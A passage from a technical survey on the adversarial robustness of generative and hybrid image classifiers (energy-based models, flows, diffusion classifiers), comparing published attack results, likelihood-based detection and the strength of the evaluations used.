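Mackowiak and colleagues released their trained models. It is unclear whether anyone has attacked them since. Zimmermann and colleagues cite the work but attacked their own score-based classifier. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) cites the IB-INN and links to the code for the ImageNet models. Until someone publishes a stronger attack, the evidence on how well these detectors withstand an informed attacker comes from one kind of attack on 200 images.

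## Energy-based hybrids and adversarial training

On ImageNet, the flow classifier with the most useful density was ten percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50. The joint energy-based model (JEM) keeps the likelihood term but does not require an invertible network. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) built JEM from an ordinary Wide ResNet and reported "considerable robustness" with little loss of accuracy.

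### A density from ordinary logits

An energy-based model assigns every image x a number E(x), its energy, and defines the density as

$$p(x)=\frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability one. Any network with a single output can serve as E. Grathwohl and colleagues take the energy from the logits f_k(x) that a classifier already computes for each class k. They set the joint density of image and class to exp(f_k(x))/Z and sum over the classes, which gives

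$$\log p(x)=\log\sum_k \exp f_k(x)-\log Z.$$

The first part is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Dividing the joint density by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax probabilities.

An ordinary classifier's predictions don't depend on the overall level of its logits. The logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.88. In a JEM, however, the second pair implies a density about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as high. Training can adjust this level to model the density without affecting the label. That may be why a JEM remains accurate when both terms of the loss have equal weight (λ = 1), while the accuracy of the flow hybrids collapsed at that setting.

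But this construction ties the density to the classifier's output. With ten classes, the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the log-density is approximately the largest logit plus a constant. If an attacker lowers the correct logit and raises a wrong one to the correct logit's original value, the label changes but the density stays about the same. A likelihood detector would miss this attack, but Grathwohl and colleagues ran only attacks that targeted the label, not ones that also tried to preserve the density.

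### Training with Langevin samples

Nobody can compute Z for a deep network, but its gradient can be estimated from the model's own samples. Training therefore raises the log-sum-exp of real images and lowers that of sampled ones. The samples come from Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient of the density and adds noise ξ at every step:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\hat x_t+\alpha\,\nabla_x\log\sum_k\exp f_k(\hat x_t)+\sigma\,\xi_t.$$

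Each training update works as follows:

1. Compute the classification loss on a batch of real images.
2. Take starting images from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, replacing about 5% of them with random noise.
3. Run 20 Langevin steps from these images.
4. Update the network to reduce the classification loss plus the log-sum-exp of the samples minus that of the real images.
5. Return the samples to the buffer.

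Grathwohl and colleagues use a step size of α = 1 and noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01, with pixel values between −1 and 1. A correct sampler with this step size would need σ = √2, which is enough noise to obscure any image. Their procedure is therefore close to plain gradient ascent, and the training only approximates maximum likelihood.

The main advantage of an energy-based hybrid over a flow is that it can use any network. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same network without the likelihood term. Grathwohl and colleagues compare JEM with flow hybrids, but apparently at λ = 1, where flow hybrids classify poorly. JEM was only about 2.4 points more accurate than the residual-flow hybrid at λ = 1/D.

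JEM can't compute an exact density without Z, so it can't report bits per dimension or have its likelihoods compared with another model's. A detector can still rank images by density, because Z is the same for all of them. When Grathwohl and colleagues used density to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, JEM's ROC-AUC was 67% and Glow's was 5%. But using the highest class probability from an ordinary Wide ResNet gave 93%.

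Training is also slow and unstable. Each Langevin step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training update, and the models regularly diverged, so the researchers restarted them with different settings. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that later versions were more stable and needed less compute, but either kept the sampling loop or replaced it with an adversarially trained generator. Researchers were still testing alternative samplers in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026). *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) describes sampling as a bottleneck for JEMs and returns to a single flow for both generation and classification.

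### The attacks on JEM

JEM can also run a few Langevin steps on an input before classifying it. These steps should move an attacked image to a nearby image of higher density, where the classifier has seen more training data. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also describes using sampling to refine an input before classification.

However, the refinement relies on the network under attack. The gradient of the log-sum-exp is

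$$\nabla_x\log\sum_k\exp f_k(x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,\nabla_x f_k(x),$$

an average of the logit gradients weighted by the class probabilities. If an attack has made the classifier nearly certain of a wrong class, the steps mainly raise that class's logit further. Refinement therefore has a better chance of correcting images near the decision boundary.

Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM with zero, one and ten refinement steps on 300 CIFAR-10 images. Their PGD attack used 40 iterations and 20 random restarts, and searched for the smallest perturbation budget that fooled the classifier on each image. The attacker could use the gradients of the refinement steps. Because refinement is random, they averaged the classifier's output over five runs and attacked the average. They also ran the boundary attack and the pointwise attack, neither of which uses gradients.

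Under both L∞ and L2 budgets, JEM was more robust than a standard classifier even without refinement, and more refinement steps made it more robust. Adversarially trained networks were more robust than JEM at many budgets. PGD was more effective than the gradient-free attacks, which suggests that the gradients were informative, though a better gradient-based attack could have found smaller changes that fooled the model.

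In another test, adversarial examples made for JEM without refinement often failed once the model used one or ten refinement steps. This is weak evidence that refinement corrects adversarial examples, because the search for the smallest perturbation budget that worked may have left these images just past the decision boundary, where almost any small movement could have restored the correct label.

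### Later tests of JEM

Two later evaluations found JEM much less robust under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of 8.20% on 512 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 26.37% with an L2 budget of 0.5. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.28% with the same L∞ budget. These figures are probably for JEM without refinement by sampling steps, so they do not settle how much those steps help.

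The original claim that JEM is more robust than a standard classifier still holds. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, PGD reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0.06% and JEM's to 7.28%, but the improvement has little practical value at this budget.

Grathwohl and colleagues had expected some robustness because training a JEM resembles adversarial training. Both methods follow gradients to find images that strongly activate the network, then change the weights to reduce that activation. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) turns this connection into a common framework that also explains why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images. But adversarial training searches within the attacker's budget around each training image, while JEM's sampling chains start from random noise and can end up anywhere. This difference may explain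 why JEM gains so little robustness to small changes.

### Adding adversarial training to a JEM

Jiang and colleagues combine the two methods in a model called EB-JDAT. It models an image x, an attacked copy x̃ and the label y together:

$$\log p(x,\tilde x,y)=\log p(y\mid\tilde x,x)+\log p(\tilde x\mid x)+\log p(x).$$

Each part contributes its own gradient to a training update:

1. For log p(x), the method draws Langevin samples and contrasts them with real images, as in a JEM.
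2. To create the attacked copies, it adds a random perturbation to each real image and takes five steps that lower the logit of the correct class. The L∞ budget is 8/255.
3. For log p(x̃ | x), it changes the network to shrink the energy gap E(x̃) − E(x) between each attacked copy and its original.
4. For log p(y | x̃, x), it trains the network to classify the attacked copies correctly, as in adversarial training.
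5. It adds the three gradients with equal weight and updates the network.

Step 3 is based on the observation that PGD changed the energy of an image by 10.18 on average in a standard classifier, 5.93 in JEM and 1.46 in an adversarially trained network. Jiang and colleagues conclude that bringing the energies of clean and adversarial images closer together makes a model robust. The correlation is less informative than it looks if they measured the energy of the image with its correct label, as they did in their plots. That energy is the negative of the correct logit, so a small change means that the attack barely lowered the correct logit.

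In EB-JDAT the average gap is 0.89, so a likelihood detector would have little difference to detect, as with Pope and colleagues' adversarially trained flows.

The next table compares EB-JDAT with other energy-based hybrids on CIFAR-10. JEM++ and SADAJEM are later versions of JEM that train faster and more stably. JEAT and WEAT are earlier methods that combine energy-based models with adversarial training. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

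| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | no | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEM++ | no | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| SADAJEM | no | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| JEAT | yes | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| WEAT | yes | 83.36% | 49.02% | 30.74 |
| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | yes | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |
| EB-JDAT with SADAJEM | yes | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

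WEAT's FID depends on a special starting point for sampling. With the initialization that JEM++ and SADAJEM use, it was 177.92.

JEM++ kept 41% accuracy under attack without adversarial training, about ten times JEM's accuracy. Both maximize the same kind of joint likelihood, so the difference must come from how they are trained. Sampling is one possible cause, since JEM starts its chains from random noise while JEM++ uses a more informative initialization. If the samples start closer to real images, training may have more effect on the region attackers search.

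EB-JDAT also outperformed nine adversarial training methods on the same network architecture, the best of which reached 55.52% accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper's introduction gives EB-JDAT's accuracy under AutoAttack as 68.76%, but its results list that figure under PGD and give 66.12% for AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. On a reduced ImageNet with 100 classes and 64×64-pixel images, EB-JDAT reached 63.02% accuracy on clean images and 32.40% under AutoAttack.

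Adversarial training on images from a diffusion model is a stronger competitor. With a million generated images, it reached 91.12% clean accuracy and 63.35% under AutoAttack, although Jiang and colleagues estimate that this takes over twenty times as much computation. Chen and colleagues measured 70.90% for a larger network of this kind, so EB-JDAT leads only among networks of the same size.

### Which term makes EB-JDAT robust

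Jiang and colleagues also trained the JEM++ version with some of the terms switched off:

| Terms in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of attacked images | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| The same, with energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| The same, with energy gap and likelihood of real images | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

Adversarial training alone accounts for nearly all of the robustness. Shrinking the energy gap adds 1.7 points and prevents the training collapse that occurred in the first version at epoch 41. The likelihood term for real images slightly improves clean accuracy and sample quality but has no measurable effect on robustness. Test-time randomness can't explain the robustness, because the attacked classifier uses no refinement steps.

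It is unclear why standard adversarial training, shown in the first row, is seven points more accurate under attack than the best of the nine published methods. The training recipe may be better in some other way, or AutoAttack may work less well on this network.

The results of the individual attacks give some reason for doubt. FAB, one of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, left accuracy at 90.52%, slightly above the reported clean accuracy. It evidently found no adversarial examples, although a version of PGD changed the label on about a quarter of all images. Attacks transferred from another network lowered accuracy to about 39%, far below the 64% under direct attack. Transferred attacks should be weaker than direct ones, but these also did unusually well against another adversarially trained model, so Jiang and colleagues may have given them a larger budget, though they do not state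 what budget they used.

The EB-JDAT paper's other checks found no sign of gradient masking. Accuracy fell to 2.29% when the perturbation budget rose to 32/255, multi-step attacks were stronger than single-step ones, and Square, which uses no gradients, was weaker than PGD. EB-JDAT is probably much more robust than JEM, but its lead over ordinary adversarial training needs an independent test.

Generative models can also support adversarial training without becoming part of the classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model both to produce training images and to guide the classifier's internal features. The combination improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. According to the paper, the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training.

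### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to an image. Chen and colleagues turned such a model into a generative classifier without adversarial training. They add noise to the input at many levels and have the model predict that noise once for each class. The average prediction error for a class gives a lower bound on log p(x | class), so they choose the class with the smallest error.

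They call the complete system the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Before classifying an image, it takes five steps that reduce the prediction error without a class label, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. This likelihood maximization resembles JEM's refinement but uses a separate, much better density model. Chen and colleagues tested each part on the same 512 images:

| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
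|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| HybViT | 95.90% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Likelihood maximization, then a Wide ResNet | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarial training (L∞) with generated images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

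HybViT trains a diffusion model for log p(x) together with a standard classification loss. It classifies well but has no adversarial robustness, which is strong evidence that a likelihood term alone does not make a classifier robust.

The score-based classifier and the diffusion classifier both choose the class with the highest estimated likelihood, but under L∞ attack the first has 0% accuracy and the second has 36%. The first computes its likelihood with a deterministic flow, while the second averages over noisy copies of the image. Noise can mask a small perturbation, so the averaging may explain the higher accuracy. When Chen and colleagues used fewer noise levels, accuracy under attack fell significantly while clean accuracy hardly changed. They attribute this to a poorer likelihood estimate, which is also possible.

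Under the L∞ budget, most of the robustness comes from likelihood maximization, which works almost as well when applied before an ordinary Wide ResNet. Likelihood maximization uses one random noise level per step, and Chen and colleagues found that this made the system much more robust than averaging over all levels.

They also calculate that an ideal diffusion classifier, one that fits both the training set and the test set perfectly, would be 100% accurate under attack. An attacked test image is still closest to its own original, which this model has stored with the correct label. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on images that a model was not fitted to.

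Chen and colleagues also did not test the full system with an exact gradient, because computing one through five steps of likelihood maximization required too much memory. They approximated it with BPDA instead. With a single step, accuracy was 69.53% with the exact gradient and 69.92% with BPDA, which supports the approximation for one step but not necessarily for five. BPDA overestimated the robustness of the purifier FlowPure, whose accuracy was much lower under a stronger attack.

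Stronger tests have also reduced the reported robustness of other diffusion defences. Chen and colleagues lowered the measured accuracy of the purifier DiffPure from 71.29% to 44.53%, and *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% with full gradients averaged over many random runs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robustness fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that several studies found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models and that PGD with averaged gradients works better. These results concern purification, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the stronger tests on the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

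### A generative classifier on discriminative features

*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) places a variational autoencoder on top of VGG, an ordinary convolutional network. The autoencoder models both the original image and the features VGG extracts from it, separately for each class. It therefore avoids the low CIFAR-10 accuracy of earlier autoencoder classifiers, which modeled only the pixels.

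Zhao and colleagues trained the ensemble on clean images only, then attacked it with 30-step PGD under an L2 budget. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed above 80% at a budget of 0.05 and was about 50% at 0.1, while plain VGG fell below 20% before the budget reached 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is a fifth of the L2 budget that Chen and colleagues used. The results therefore do not show that the ensemble is more robust than a diffusion classifier or an adversarially trained network.

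They credit the generative part, but noise could also be responsible. At test time the model samples two latent variables, one of which is meant to represent the adversarial perturbation. During training they set this variable to zero, and the network that samples it does not appear in the simplified training objective. As described, that network may only add random noise to the classifier. The PGD attack does not average its gradients over these samples, so it may have been weaker against the ensemble than against plain VGG.

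## How the weight on the likelihood term trades accuracy for robustness

All the hybrid flows have a weight that sets the balance between modeling the density and predicting the labels, but the papers define it differently. Ardizzone and colleagues and Mackowiak and colleagues both call it β. With β = 1, the classifier in the first paper misclassifies 62% of CIFAR-10 images, while the one in the second was the hardest to attack of the paper's ImageNet classifiers. Comparing the results requires converting the weights to a common scale.

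### Converting the weights to one scale

Dividing the objective of Nalisnick and colleagues by λ and reversing its sign gives the IB-INN loss with β = 1/λ. Since log p(x) grows with the number of dimensions D, the per-dimension weight γ is a better common scale. It belongs to the loss

$$-\frac{\log p(x)}{D}-\gamma\log p(y\mid x),\qquad \gamma=\frac{\beta}{D}=\frac{1}{\lambda D}.$$

At γ = 1, one nat of label log-probability counts as much as one nat of log-density per dimension. The weights λ = 10/D, 1/D, 0.1/D and 0.01/D that Nalisnick and colleagues used correspond to γ = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Ardizzone and colleagues also multiply the whole loss by 2/(1 + γ) to keep its size steady, so they can use the same learning rate for every γ.

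Fetaya and colleagues' reweighted Glow uses λ = 1/(D + 1), so its γ is 1 + 1/D, or 1.0003 on CIFAR-10. Their heavily weighted PixelCNN++ has a γ of about 1,000. The split variant has no exact γ, because its extra classification loss applies only to the small part of z that holds the logits.

The reported test losses show that the β in the ImageNet paper is γ, not the β of the CIFAR-10 paper, although the ImageNet paper writes its loss without dividing by D. Between the models with β = 0 and β = 1, the likelihood loss rises from −3.11 to −1.90, by 1.21 nats, or 1.75 bits. The bits per dimension also rise by 1.75, from 2.59 to 4.34, so the reported loss is already per dimension. If it were a total over all 150,528 dimensions, a rise of 1.21 nats would add only 0.00001 bits per dimension. The other models match to within 0.01 bits. From β = 0 to β = ∞, for example, both figures rise by 44.42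 bits.

The accuracies point the same way. Plain class-conditional likelihood classified only 2% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, while the ImageNet model with β = 1 reached 67% on ten times as many classes. The papers' symbols correspond as follows:

| Training objective | λ | β, CIFAR-10 paper | β, ImageNet paper | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain class-conditional likelihood | 1 | 1 | 0.0000066 | 1/D |
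| Balanced loss | 1/D | 3,072 | 1 | 1 |
| Classification only | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The models still differ after the conversion makes their likelihood weights equivalent. For example, the likelihood term can pull the IB-INN's class centres together, but it does not act on the parameters of a linear head.

### The combined results

In the table below, "change" is the average colour difference per pixel that the CW attack made, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Detection" is the ROC-AUC of the likelihood detector on the attacked images. Both are for κ = 0.01 and an attacker who ignores the detector. Empty cells mean the study did not report the value.

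| Data | Model | γ | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Change | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ | 1/D | 25.5% | 3.05 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | IB-INN network | 1/D | 38.3% | 4.81 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-conditional Glow | 1/D | 56.8% | 3.47 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual-flow hybrid | 1/D | 70.3% | 3.39 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-conditional Glow | 1 | 83.2% | 3.54 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | IB-INN | 1 | 89.7% | 5.25 | | |
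| CIFAR-10 | Residual-flow hybrid | 1 | 90.5% | 3.62 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ | 1,000 | 85.8% | 3.34 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | IB-INN network | ∞ | 91.3% | 17.27 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual-flow hybrid | ∞ | 91.8% | | | |
| SVHN | Glow with linear head | 0.1 | 92.7% | 2.23 | | |
| SVHN | Glow with linear head | 1 | 94.8% | 2.40 | | |
| SVHN | Glow with linear head | 10 | 95.1% | 3.35 | | |
| SVHN | Glow with linear head | ∞ | 95.7% | 15.40 | | |
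| ImageNet | Flow classifier | 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.016 | 91.7% |
| ImageNet | Flow classifier | 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.014 | 77.3% |
| ImageNet | Flow classifier | 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 | 0.012 | 49.9% |
| ImageNet | Flow classifier | 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.009 | 65.0% |
| ImageNet | Flow classifier | 16 | 75.5% | 17.43 | 0.008 | 72.7% |
| ImageNet | Flow classifier | 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.008 | 77.6% |
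| ImageNet | Flow classifier | ∞ | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.007 | 56.3% |

Only the ImageNet study measured robustness at several weights. Fetaya and colleagues attacked their reweighted Glow, but did not attack a version with a clearly different weight. They also report attack success within a fixed budget and detection at a single threshold, so their results don't fit in the last two columns.

On CIFAR-10, most of the accuracy gain comes from raising γ from 1/D to 1, which adds 20 percentage points for the residual-flow hybrid, 26 for Glow and 51 for the IB-INN. Raising γ from 1 to ∞, which removes the likelihood term, adds only 1.3 points for the residual-flow hybrid and 1.6 for the IB-INN. On ImageNet, the same change adds nine points.

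Equal values of γ can therefore mean different balances on different data. Ardizzone and colleagues found this on CIFAR-100, where models with γ = 1 and γ = 10 behaved almost like a model without a likelihood term, and γ = 0.1 gave the best compromise. They explain that a harder task has a larger classification loss, which has more influence at the same weight. But on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, the model with γ = 1 was far from behaving like one without a likelihood term, so the difficulty of the task cannot be the only factor.

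### The exchange rate on ImageNet

Lowering β from ∞ to 1 reduces accuracy from 76.3% to 67.3%, a 38% increase in errors. It also roughly doubles the perturbation needed for an attack, from 0.007 to 0.016.

As β falls, each gain in robustness takes a larger loss of accuracy. Lowering β from ∞ to 4 reduces accuracy by 2.6 points and increases robustness by 0.005, more than half of the total improvement. Lowering it from 4 to 1 reduces accuracy by another 6.4 points and increases robustness by only 0.004. The published changes have three decimals, so the gain from a single step is uncertain, but the last halving of β clearly gives up much accuracy for little robustness, losing 4.4 points for a gain of about half a grey level.

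The trade-off looks better for the designer if the attacker also tries to hide from the detector. With the strongest detection penalty, the attacker's change rises from 0.009 at β = ∞ to 0.031 at β = 1, a factor of 3.4. However, the two changes are not directly comparable, because detection is near chance at β = ∞ and 75% at β = 1.

Mackowiak and colleagues expect the change needed for a successful attack to keep growing below β = 1, but suspect that accuracy would then become unsatisfactory. They did not train a classifier in that range, but they did attack the flow with β = 0, where the average change was 0.033 and the detector's ROC-AUC was 99.8%. When the attack targeted the detector, ROC-AUC was still 98.8% and the change grew to 0.123. This fits the expected trend, but the β = 0 model was trained without labels, so it is not a classifier and its Gaussians do not correspond to the ImageNet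 classes. The attacker only had to move an image from one arbitrary Gaussian to another.

The model with the best detection in the study therefore cannot classify. Whether a usable classifier, for example at β = 0.5, could keep some of that detection ability is an open question. CIFAR-10 would be a good dataset for testing this, since the balanced models lose so little accuracy on it.

### Why detection falls and rises again

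As β rises on ImageNet, accuracy and bits per dimension rise steadily, and the change an attack needs gets smaller or stays the same. But detection falls from 91.7% at β = 1 to chance at β = 4, rises to 77.6% at β = 32, and drops to 56.3% when the likelihood term is removed.

The pattern is too large to be sampling error, since a ROC-AUC near 50% has a standard error of two to three points with 200 attacked images. The attacks with κ = 1 gave almost the same sequence (92.3%, 77.6%, 48.9%, 65.3%, 72.8%, 78.9% and 59.1%), as did a one-tailed version of the detector. But these repetitions used the same images and the same trained networks, one for each β, so a quirk of one training run could still have contributed.

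The detector with β = 4 can still separate images with added Gaussian noise from normal ones, with a ROC-AUC of 92.7%. This ROC-AUC falls steadily from 95.3% at β = 1 to 81.6% at β = 32, then drops to 39.5% at β = ∞. But the added noise is far stronger than the attack, which at β = 4 changes pixels by only about three grey levels.

Mackowiak and colleagues do not explain the pattern, so what follows is conjecture. The detector may pick up different traces of an attack at low and high β. At low β, the density is sensitive to unnatural fine detail, including the noise in an attacked image. As β rises, this sensitivity weakens and the attacks need less noise. At the same time, the classification term may stretch the latent space along the directions that separate the classes. An attack moves the image along these directions, so even a small change in the pixels could shift the log-density. At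 β = 4, the sensitivity to noise may have faded before the stretching is strong enough to compensate.

This account could also explain the drop at β = ∞. Without a likelihood term, nothing keeps the latent vectors of genuine images near the Gaussians. Their log-densities may then vary so widely that the shift caused by an attack no longer stands out. One could test this by measuring, for each β, how much an attack changes the log-determinant and the Gaussian part of the log-density, each relative to its spread among genuine images.

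The one-tailed scores count against another possible explanation, that attacks lower the density at small β and raise it at large β. The two-sided detector reacts to both changes, so detection would dip where the effect passes through zero. But if the one-tailed test rejects only low densities, as its name suggests, attacks that raise the density should have pushed its scores below 50%, and they lie between 63.8% and 76.2% for β = 8 to 32.

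The attacks also push images past the decision boundary by different amounts. The fooled classifier's average confidence is 100% at β = 1 and β = 2, but only 59% to 72% from β = 8 to β = 32. Images far past the boundary may be easier to detect, which would inflate the detection scores at low β. This cannot explain the dip in detection at β = 4, however, where confidence is 96% but detection is at chance.

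### The older theory of blended objectives

Combining generative and discriminative training is a much older idea than normalizing flows. Ardizzone and colleagues credit Bouchard and Triggs (2004), among others, with studying how a single parameter can balance the strengths of the two approaches, though only for very simple models.

According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Lasserre, Bishop and Minka objected in 2006 that a weighted sum of the two objectives does not necessarily represent a unified model. For example, minimizing the IB-INN loss means maximizing p(x)p(y | x)^β, which is a joint probability only when β = 1. With β = 2, class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, which sum to 0.68 instead of 1. Lasserre and colleagues proposed giving the generative and discriminative parts separate parameters and tying them together with a prior. A prior that forces the parameters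 to be equal gives ordinary generative training, while one that leaves them independent gives a purely discriminative classifier.

The weight's effect depends on whether the model can represent the data distribution exactly. If it can, the true distribution minimizes both the likelihood loss and the classification loss, so with unlimited data every positive weight leads to the same classifier. With limited data, the likelihood term can still help, because it lets the model learn from the whole image and not only from the label.

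If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the data, different parameter values optimize the two terms. For example, suppose a model fits one unit-variance Gaussian to each class on a line. The second class is a Gaussian around +1. The first is a Gaussian around −1, except that 10% of its members form a distant group around −11. Maximizing class-conditional likelihood alone places each centre at its class average, −2 for the first class and +1 for the second. The boundary lies halfway between them, at −0.5, and the classifier errs on 17.2% of inputs.

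The distant group has little effect on the classification term, since the classifier gets those inputs right anyway. This term moves the centres to about −1.05 and +0.95, which puts the boundary at −0.05 and lowers the error to 15.0%. It also lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.22 nats per input. Without the distant group, both terms would put the centres at −1 and +1, so there would be no trade-off between them.

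The theory also limits how steep the trade can be. Let X be the likelihood loss per dimension and Y the classification loss. Suppose model A is optimal for the weight γ_A and model B for a larger weight γ_B. Each model must have the lower total loss under its own weight, which implies

$$\gamma_A\,(Y_A-Y_B)\;\le\;X_B-X_A\;\le\;\gamma_B\,(Y_A-Y_B).$$

Raising γ from γ_A to γ_B therefore never increases the classification loss at the optimum, and for each nat that this loss falls, the log-likelihood falls by between γ_A and γ_B nats per dimension.

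The ImageNet models exceed this limit on the test images. From β = 1 to β = 2, the classification loss falls by 0.26 nats and the likelihood loss rises by 1.25, a ratio of 4.8, while the theory allows at most 2. Even when both models are scored with a weight of 2, the one trained with β = 1 has a lower total test loss. The limit applies to the training data and assumes perfect optimization. Overfitting is one likely explanation, because part of the classification gain in training may not carry over to new images. Label smoothing and incomplete training could also contribute.

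Similarly, on SVHN the linear-head hybrid with γ = 10 is slightly more accurate than the one with γ = 1, but both its test losses are worse. Its classification loss is 0.260 nats rather than 0.253, and its density loss is nearly one bit per dimension higher.

If limited data and misspecification both matter, an intermediate weight can beat both extremes. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit this. On MNIST, adding a very small likelihood term (γ = 100) lowered the linear-head hybrid's test classification loss from 0.082 to 0.035 nats, although the error rate rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, the IB-INN was best calibrated at an intermediate weight, with a combined calibration error of 1.26% at γ = 1, compared with 3.98% without the likelihood term and 12.61% for plain class-conditional likelihood. On SVHN, however, every likelihood weight made both the loss and the error worse.

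Misspecification may also help explain the CIFAR-10 rows with γ = 1/D, where accuracy ranges from 25% to 70% at the same weight. Affine coupling networks can in theory approximate any density, a result that Ardizzone and colleagues use in their proofs, but real networks are finite and imperfectly trained, and the low accuracies suggest that they remain far from that ideal. A model that fits the images and their classes better should face a smaller trade-off. The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues supports this, since it reached 95% accuracy by maximizing the class-conditional likelihood alone. However, the older theory covers only accuracy on data from the training distribution, not accuracy under attack.

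## How strong the attacks in these studies were

The size of the change that a successful attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would fool the model, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A success still proves that a change of that size can fool the model, whatever a better attack might find. For example, PGD fooled Zimmermann and colleagues' score-based classifier on every image they tested. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

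### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make attacks fail, was common among early defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose inventors claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget of 0.031.

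They distinguish three causes of masking and suggest a remedy for each:

- Gradients can be missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step or numerical instability. BPDA runs the model normally but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. For a purifier, whose output resembles its input, the approximation can be the identity.
- Gradients can be random because the model uses randomness at test time. The attacker then averages them over many random draws.
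- Gradients can vanish or explode in a very long computation, such as a refinement loop. The attacker can search instead over inputs that the loop leaves unchanged.

JEM's refinement steps combine a loop with random noise, so they could cause the last two problems.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking:

1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
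3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
5. A much larger budget does not increase the success rate.

An attack with more information or more freedom should do at least as well as one with less, so a worse result means its search failed.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Adding a density penalty to CW is therefore only a first attempt at attacking a flow with a likelihood detector, and if it fails, that is weak evidence that the detector works.

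### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Standardized attacks at least rule out the most common mistakes. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. Two are versions of APGD that maximize different losses. FAB uses gradients to search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square changes random square patches without using gradients. A model's prediction on an image counts as robust only if it stays correct under all four attacks. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

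RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank robust classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The last column below gives the average clean accuracy lost relative to an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

| Data and budget | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, AutoAttack | All models, average under AutoAttack | Average loss of clean accuracy |
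|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

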